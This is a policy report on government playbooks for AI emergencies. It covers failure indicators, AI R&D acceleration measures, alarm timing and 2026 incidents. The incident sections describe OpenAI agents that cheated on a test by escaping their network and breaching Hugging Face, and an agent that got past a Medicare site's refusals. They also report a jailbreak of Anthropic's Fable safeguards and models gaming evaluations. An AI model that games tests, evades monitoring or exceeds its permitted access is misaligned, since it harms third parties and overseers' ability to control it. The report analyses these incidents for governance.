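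A playbook can make officials feel safer than they are. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, suggests that years of planning for influenza may have led decision-makers to expect the wrong kind of virus. Similarly, officials who had practised only for model theft might look for a foreign spy while an AI system was copying itself.

A long plan can also be less reliable than it looks. If a plan has eight steps that must all work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 43% chance of working. If rehearsals raise each step's chance to 98%, the plan's chance rises to 85%.

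In *At the End of Every Pandemic*, Goldschmidt (2022) argues that governments must repeatedly exercise a playbook, evaluate the results and update it. Exercises alone are not enough. In October 2016, Britain's Exercise Cygnus showed that a flu pandemic would leave England's health service short of ventilators, protective equipment and intensive-care beds, but according to *Fail to Prepare and you Prepare to Fail*, the government does not appear to have fixed the problems before COVID-19. In the United States, Lurie (2021) told the Senate that the health department had spent nine months on a pandemic exercise in the year before COVID-19. According to HSGAC, the department's report on its 2019 exercise found that the country could not make enough protective equipment. The report came out in January 2020, when the virus was already spreading.

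Each failure in a rehearsal should be assigned to a named person, with a deadline and a budget for fixing it. It also helps to set the pass marks beforehand. In a rehearsal of a model theft, for example, the duty officer might have ten minutes to disconnect the servers, and the FBI six hours to obtain usable access records. Somebody outside the team should write the scenario and keep it secret from them. It might include complications, such as the government lead being on a plane or half the phone numbers being wrong.

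The people who test the plan also need a way to be heard. War on the Rocks published an account by a team that challenged two assumptions in American military plans in 2013: that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for planning around them without an order, and nobody required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers. An AI playbook could avoid this by giving its critics a regular meeting with the official who would use it.

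## Which signs show early enough that a strategy is failing?

A playbook's trigger goes off when an emergency is starting or has already begun. A government also needs earlier signs that its strategy is failing, because budgets, factories and agreements with allies take months or longer to change.

### When the forecast is right and the strategy fails

Some indicators show which future is arriving, while others show that an assumption behind the strategy is false, and officials can easily confuse the two. Suppose the United States relies on keeping a technical lead over China, and AI starts to improve much faster than expected. The strategy was meant for fast progress, so it may be working well. But if Chinese companies match each new American model within three weeks, the strategy is failing, even if AI is improving slowly.

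A strategy can also fail when its planners predict the future correctly. Officials might correctly forecast a long innovation race with China and then lose much of the benefit because the armed forces take years to adopt new models. An intelligence agency that only updated the odds of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds would miss this failure, since none of their three questions is about adoption.

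The easiest figures to collect are often the least useful. For example, a government can count the smuggled chips it has seized without learning whether China has fallen further behind.

### From an assumption to a decision

Planners can find signs of failure by listing what has to be true for the strategy to work and asking what they would see if each assumption were false, much as assumption-based planning derives its signposts. They also decide beforehand how they would respond to each sign. A good sign is something they would rarely see if the assumption were true. An impressive new Chinese model is a poor sign that Chinese companies are catching up, because they will release impressive models either way.

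The table does this for a strategy of keeping a technical lead. The numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | What officials would see if it were false | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are well behind | The best Chinese model trails by less than four months on unpublished tests, two quarters in a row | The National Security Council removes the head start from its plans within 30 days |
| Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Another developer reproduces a major new capability within eight weeks | The White House asks Congress to fund defences against attackers who have the same AI |
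| A shortage of chips holds China back | A Chinese company matches American models using mostly Chinese chips | The Commerce Department reassesses the export controls within 60 days |
| The United States puts its lead to use | A year after a model's release, few military units use it | The Defense Department moves money from research to adoption |
| American companies control their own systems | Outsiders discover an escaped AI agent before its developer does | Independent testers check the company's controls before its riskiest work continues |

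A shrinking gap between American and Chinese AI could mean either that Chinese companies are copying American models or that they no longer need American chips. A government that watched only the gap could easily tighten the wrong policy.

Officials should also set a date by which a strategy should have shown results, because otherwise its supporters can always ask for more time. For example, Anthropic has argued that tighter export controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Washington did both and the lead was no wider a year later, that would count against the argument.

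### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about threefold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

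The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Doubling the horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

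The larger dispute is over whether the tests resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they badly overstate what AI can do inside AI companies, where tasks are messier. His evidence includes data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. That is modest next to the benchmark trend, but the figure was 23% in March, so the same data also show rapid progress.

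AI still does worst on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although Newsroom America reports that the newest models have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it in a year. A government should decide in advance whether its trigger refers to benchmark tasks or real work, because AI will probably reach any given level on benchmarks first.

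### How much AI research is done by AI

If AI took over most AI research, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and the people in charge might no longer understand what they were building. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures because no single one captures how far this has gone. They include how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Some combinations are especially worrying, such as a company letting AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's output, since those defects are a reason to rely on AI less.

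*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes a ladder of research skills that rises from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and setting a research strategy. Benchmarks can give early warning because a model usually has a skill before companies rely on it, but the researchers knew of none for the top two rungs. Evidence about those two skills might appear only shortly before full automation, so the researchers suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. Hiring and spending figures reflect real use, but they usually change later than benchmark scores.

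Most recently, a METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the benchmark estimate was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but 1.4 times when METR included every developer's.

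Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence. But even a true twelvefold gain on some tasks could leave the company only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by

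1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. With k = 12, the total is about 2 when s is 55%. The other 45% of the work takes as long as before and holds everything else back.

People at the workshop disagreed about whether such bottlenecks would last, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one expert sees a deep limitation and another sees poor software that somebody will soon fix. It would help to ask both in advance which results would change their minds. If neither can name any, the indicator will not settle their argument, and officials should choose another one or plan for both possibilities.

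### The lag and the speed of copying

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from two to three months (Asia Society) to eight months (Institute for Progress). In June 2026, Threat Beat, a cybersecurity publication, estimated that companies had three to five months to strengthen their systems before foreign adversaries could use comparable AI at scale. These estimates do not all measure the same thing, since a rival may have a capable model for some time before it can use it widely.

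The lag also depends on whether it is measured from when a company first has a model or from when it releases it. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only if one counts models it has not released. Suppose a company keeps a model to itself for five months, and an open model, which anyone can download and run, matches it three months after its release. The open model trails by eight months, but a hospital that first hears of the new capability at the release has only three months to prepare.

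The speed of copying should be measured separately from the overall lag. A rival may be eight months behind overall and still reproduce one dangerous skill in weeks, especially if the developer has published the method. CAISI could keep a set of secret tests and record when any model first passes each one, then when the first Chinese model and the first open model do. A shrinking delay would show that the "hard to copy" assumption was becoming less reliable, even if the average lag had not changed.

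### Incidents and near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a problem earlier. But their number is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard people look. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and a security company also disclosed possible cases. The count rose sharply, partly because people had started checking.

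CNAS (2026) warns that the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". A fall in reported escapes could therefore mean that companies have become safer or that they are disclosing less. Officials would learn more from the number of escapes per million hours of agent activity, or from how long developers take to notice an escape. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, points out that OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. If that delay were growing across the industry, it would be a bad sign for any strategy that relied on companies to control their own systems.

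### How early an alarm has to come

Suppose the most advanced AI system gains a dangerous capability in month T. Open models match it L months later, and a defence takes B months to build. To be ready in time, the government must start building by month

T + L − B

If open models trail the frontier by eight months and the defence takes 18 months to build, building has to start at least ten months before the frontier reaches the capability. The table gives the latest start for other cases, relative to the month the frontier reaches the capability.

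| Lag of open models | 6-month defence | 18-month defence | 36-month defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months before | 15 months before | 33 months before |
| 8 months | 2 months after | 10 months before | 28 months before |
| 12 months | 6 months after | 6 months before | 24 months before |

If officials wait for proof that the capability exists, only the six-month defence can be ready in time, and only if the lag is long enough. They have to start any slower defence on the basis of a forecast. These figures leave out the time it takes to decide. If the lag is eight months and Congress needs four months to approve the money, the warning for an 18-month defence has to come 14 months before the capability exists.

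Officials can turn such a date into a trigger. Suppose they expect the capability to arrive when AI can complete 100-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach about 18 hours ten months before then, and they should start building at that point. If they assume it doubles every seven months, they will set the trigger at 37 hours and start about four months late if the faster trend is right. On that trend, a 2.3-fold error in the time horizon itself would shift the date by almost five months.

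Shortening the building time may be easier than improving the forecast. If the government pays for designs and signs contracts now, it might cut that time from 18 months to ten. With a lag of eight months, it could then wait to start building until two months before the frontier reaches the capability.

### How far to trust an alarm

An early alarm may also be false. Suppose AI crosses a dangerous threshold in 5% of quarters, and an indicator catches 80% of the crossings but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. Over 400 quarters, the indicator would catch 16 of the 20 crossings and give false alarms in 38 of the other 380 quarters. Only 16 of its 54 alarms, or about 30%, would be real.

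If a second indicator is equally good and independent of the first, both will go off in 64% of crossings and in just 1% of quiet quarters. When they agree, the chance of a real crossing is

(0.05 × 0.64) / (0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.01)

or about 77%. However, a government that waits for both will miss 36% of crossings instead of 20%. It would do better to respond in steps. One alarm could justify extra tests and a call to the companies, and two could justify spending serious money.

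Real indicators are seldom independent. METR's time horizon and Anthropic's own index both rely heavily on tasks that are easy to check, so a model that improved only at such tasks would raise both. Analysts read one another's reports, and a rival's deception can fool several of them at once. Suppose two indicators still catch the same crossings, but when one gives a false alarm, the other does too half the time instead of one time in ten. When both signal a crossing, it would then be real only about 40% of the time. A benchmark and a measure of company spending are more likely to be wrong for different reasons than two benchmarks are.

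The 5% is a guess, and under deep uncertainty officials may not agree on it. An alarm from this indicator multiplies the odds of a crossing by eight, whatever they were before. An official who started at 1% should now put the probability of a crossing at about 7%, while one who started at 20% should put it at 67%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same alarm, but they may want very different responses.

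### Warnings that leaders did not act on

Studies of surprise attacks suggest that collecting better information will not be enough to spot a failing strategy early. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) showed that American officials had many signs of a coming Japanese attack in 1941 but could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant ones. Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) reviewed the best-known intelligence failures and found that the leaders who received the analysis made the worst mistakes most often, analysts made them occasionally, and the people who collected the information seldom did.

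Easterly finds the same pattern in later disasters. Before the September 11 attacks, an FBI memo flagged suspicious students at Arizona flight schools. Engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, and several analyses predicted that a tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant's defences.

Hindsight makes this pattern look stronger than it is. Large organisations produce so many warnings that investigators can nearly always find one that fits the disaster, and they rarely study the warnings that leaders were right to ignore. False alarms also do harm. In May 1973, Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come. That October, its military intelligence chief again thought war unlikely, and Israel did not call up most of its reserves until the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

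There were plenty of warnings about AI in 2026. In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies said that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). In September, after the escapes and the employees' letter, Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). President Trump told a reporter that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about losing to China. He had heard the warning and drawn a different conclusion from it, as had many computer scientists who thought the danger overstated, so more data of the same kind would probably not have changed his mind.

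In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, the columnist Thomas Friedman says he would rather be remembered for a false alarm than be caught unprepared by the disaster. That rule is sensible for responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as protecting water systems and power grids, but it is a poor rule for responses that could start a conflict.

### A weekly council on AI risks

Easterly wants the federal government to force decisions by convening an AI risks council every week, with technical leaders from the top AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what the government should do if it is true.

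Each meeting would produce a classified assessment that set out the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps in knowledge and concrete steps. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. At CISA she ran a similar but less powerful partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. She says it showed that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government brings them together for a clear purpose.

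The proposal addresses the weakness Betts found by requiring a named person to respond to each warning. By November the White House had an official who might fill that role. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* describes Jay Clayton, the head of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, as responsible for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats.

But a council that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week will often be wrong. If it raised a false alarm at one meeting in ten, it would raise about five a year, and the official might soon stop listening. The council should therefore give probabilities, record how its earlier warnings turned out, and include someone whose job is to argue for the harmless explanation.

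The companies' experts understand the systems best, but they would be helping to judge whether their own employers were dangerous. Without a new law, the council would also depend on what the companies chose to share.

### Measures that companies control

This dependence makes AI different from many of the famous intelligence failures, because much of the best evidence never reaches the government. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern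 is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the details from a government that has secure offices.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR and similar groups get access only at the companies' discretion. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals to protect each company's secrets. But totals would not show which company had a problem, so a government would still need each company's figures for any measure attached to a trigger. OpenAI itself wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

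People also start to game a measure once something important depends on it. A company can train its models for a particular test, or stop just short of a threshold. AI systems can cheat too. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly looked up hidden information that could help it pass METR's tests. Models can also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Secret tests that change often make gaming harder, but they also make results harder to compare from year to year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled their November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

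Thresholds cause problems even when everyone is honest. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. If a government had set a trigger at exactly two, a rounding decision could have determined whether it acted.

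A government can avoid such arguments by deciding beforehand what to do when the evidence is unclear or missing. If the plausible range includes the threshold, or if the company has withheld the figure, officials could treat the trigger as met until the company shows otherwise. That would be too harsh if meeting the trigger meant shutting down a model, but if it only meant testing by the government, the rule would be reasonable and would give the company a good reason to share the figure.

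## How have governments handled AI emergencies so far?

In June 2026, the US government received a disputed warning about an AI model and had no agreed rule for responding. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline for almost three weeks. During that time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, but Australia didn't learn of the breach until September. Other OpenAI agents set off an internal alarm shortly before they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

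Nobody can rerun these events, so any account of what better preparation would have changed is a judgement made with hindsight.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos had fewer, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

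On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about the planned launch and that the government had not objected.

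Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they did not describe. The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

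Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick told him this was the goal.

The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the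 same exploit. The company has an interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that other models had the same capability.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected the company's earlier changes as inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

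The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Frenkel and Swanson also report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

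### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but it had never sent one this broad. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners everywhere.

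*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, mainly questions whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. The user never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because it lets foreign companies distil the model. But a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from finished software, and the department does not normally restrict software for that reason.

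On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process the law requires, whether other public models could do the same things, and who would decide when Fable could return. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada also sued.

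The question about other models was probably the most important one, and officials could have answered it fairly quickly. If CAISI had been ready to try Amazon's method on a dozen public models within a day or two, officials would have known whether the method unlocked anything new. They would also have needed a way to judge a borderline result. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find.

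A playbook could have offered a response between doing nothing and an open-ended ban. Suppose withdrawing the models costs customers $50 million a day and the comparison takes two days. If the alarm were false, a suspension that lapsed after two days unless tests confirmed the danger would cost $100 million, while the actual 19-day withdrawal would cost $950 million. If the danger were real, officials could extend the suspension without losing any protection. The longer shutdown did put more pressure on Anthropic, which strengthened safeguards it had just defended.

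### The alarm before the Hugging Face breach

In the same weeks, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
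|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4 | An outage led OpenAI to discover that agents had compromised an internal software store | OpenAI cleared the message board and fixed the flaw by July 6, then resumed training |
| Two days later | The agents rebuilt the message board in another way and began looking outside the company for answers to the test | Hugging Face later detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems |
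| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible | Hugging Face continued its investigation |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The two companies investigated together |

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI says they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break in. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

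Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test until it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Until then, Hugging Face could not rule out that criminals or a foreign state were responsible. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had struggled with the same uncertainty about who was behind an attack.

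The companies made the important decisions before July 21. Quartz (2026) reports that earlier in July the Trump administration finished evaluating the GPT-5.6 family, which includes one of the models involved, and approved it for broad release. But a review before release was unlikely to prevent this breach, because the agents escaped from an internal test in which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards.

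OpenAI had an indicator 24 days before its announcement, but it seems to have lacked a trigger that required a set response instead of leaving the decision to on-call staff. One such trigger would be a rule to stop any test whose agents leave their permitted part of the network. Even a small chance of a breach would justify the interruption, just as a suspected theft justifies cutting off servers. After July 4, a playbook could also have required somebody outside the team to confirm the repair before training resumed. Either step would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

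A government could have helped most by identifying the source of the attack. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical details to one office, and that office had immediately asked every leading AI company to check its logs, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. He wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use AI internally.

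Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, so it didn't send the stolen credentials or other attack data to anyone else. Willison (2026), a software developer, considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models makes software harder to protect. A government that withdraws a powerful model in an emergency also takes it away from defenders, so a playbook should say which defenders keep access.

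### Eighty-four days and a public mailbox

On June 18, while Fable was offline, an OpenAI agent in another internal test was researching Australian spending on medicine. The website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of the agent's requests. The agent got around the restrictions, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

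| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI found it | June 18 to August 11 | 54 |
| From the discovery until OpenAI told Australia | August 11 to September 10 | 30 |
| From the notice until Australia's cyber agency knew | September 10 to September 15 | 5 |
| From then until the public announcement | September 15 to September 24 | 9 |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review of its agents' activity, which it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face attack. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company says it spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report software flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, took another five days to tell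 the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence.

The damage seems to have been small. The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and investigators have found no sign that it reached patient records. They are still checking whether it also got into three other government sites. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set up a task force to examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach, whether the agent's actions broke the law and whether the law needs to change. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told them that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion.

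Faster reporting would have helped, but less than the political anger suggests. A 72-hour limit like the FRONTIER Act's, counted from the discovery, would have moved the notice from September 10 to August 14, but Australia would still have waited 57 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, so better monitoring would probably have saved more time. The website was already refusing the agent's requests. If it had also alerted staff when a visitor kept trying to get past the refusals, Australia might have found the breach in June.

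Under an American reporting law, the notice might also go to Washington instead of Canberra, so Australia needs either its own rule or a US promise to pass reports on at once. A current contact list, a basic part of a playbook, would have made the public mailbox unnecessary and perhaps prevented the five-day delay that followed.

### A voluntary framework that few can read

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to advanced AI. A company can let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, and that the partners' own testing may delay a public release further. A classified process determines which models the executive order covers. The order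 rules out mandatory licensing and sets up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws.

The government had until the beginning of August to work out the details. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a framework at the White House, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public does not know which capabilities bring a model under review or who gets early access. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) whether companies in the framework could share their models with foreign governments. If they cannot, Britain could lose the kind of early look it had at Fable.

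CAISI does much of the technical work. By May 2026, it had voluntary testing agreements with every major American AI company and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Its part in the Fable repairs shows that it can test safeguards under pressure. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and the Institute for Progress thinks it needs more money.

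None of this would have resolved the Fable dispute by itself. Government testers had already examined Fable's safeguards, and another company raised the alarm after the release. The OpenAI agents were inside the company's own tests, where a review before release would probably not have found them. The clearinghouse might have helped Hugging Face and Australia repair the flaws, but only after somebody had noticed the intrusions. The main thing the United States lacks is an arrangement for dangers that appear after a release or don't involve one. The weekly council that Easterly proposes would cover some of these.

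Congress has given the Pentagon a more explicit instruction to prepare for AGI. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study the path towards AGI and develop policy for it. The committee could write useful scenarios and playbooks for the armed forces, but as a planning body it would have had little role on the night of June 12.

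### Licensing without a law

Groups that seldom agree about regulation have all complained that the government's approach is not truly voluntary. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as the start of an involuntary approval system. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

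OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and at first gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, accepts extensive safety testing but objects to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. An executive order cannot create a licensing system without a law behind it, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block such an order. But a company that fears losing its best product overnight may comply without going to court.

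The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that other companies cannot tell what would bring a similar order or how to get one lifted, because the government negotiated privately with Anthropic. Secrecy also makes it hard to show that an order is fair. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how its AI could be used in war. Some people therefore suspected that the government had singled the company out, and without published criteria, outsiders could not check.

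The government cited national security. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any that did would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first.

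These are serious reasons, since a model with such abilities could do a great deal of harm during a long hearing. Mayer Brown finds that what was publicly known about the models gave the government's concern a factual basis. Just Security also notes that the Commerce Department may have no tool except private, one-off letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. But the lack of other tools is a reason for Congress to provide a better one. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and fair process.

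The government also does not need to keep its criteria for reviewing AI models secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, accepts that the government should review advanced models before release. She points out that it has long published the limits in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. In the same way, AI companies could know which capabilities trigger a review without seeing the tests. Some companies would try to stay just below those thresholds, so the government would also need the power to act on an unexpected danger, with a short time limit and a written explanation.

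On the public evidence, the government had reason to investigate Amazon's report immediately but not to keep Fable offline for 19 days. Classified evidence might change that conclusion, so a law could let a judge or a congressional committee see such evidence within days.

### Preparations in Europe and Britain

When the US government cut off Fable, European users lost access too, and their governments had no say. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) worry about this kind of dependence in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. They think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. After assessing Europe's awareness of advanced AI, competitive position and existing strategies, they conclude that it is not adequately prepared. European AI companies trail the leaders by six to 12 months, and Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

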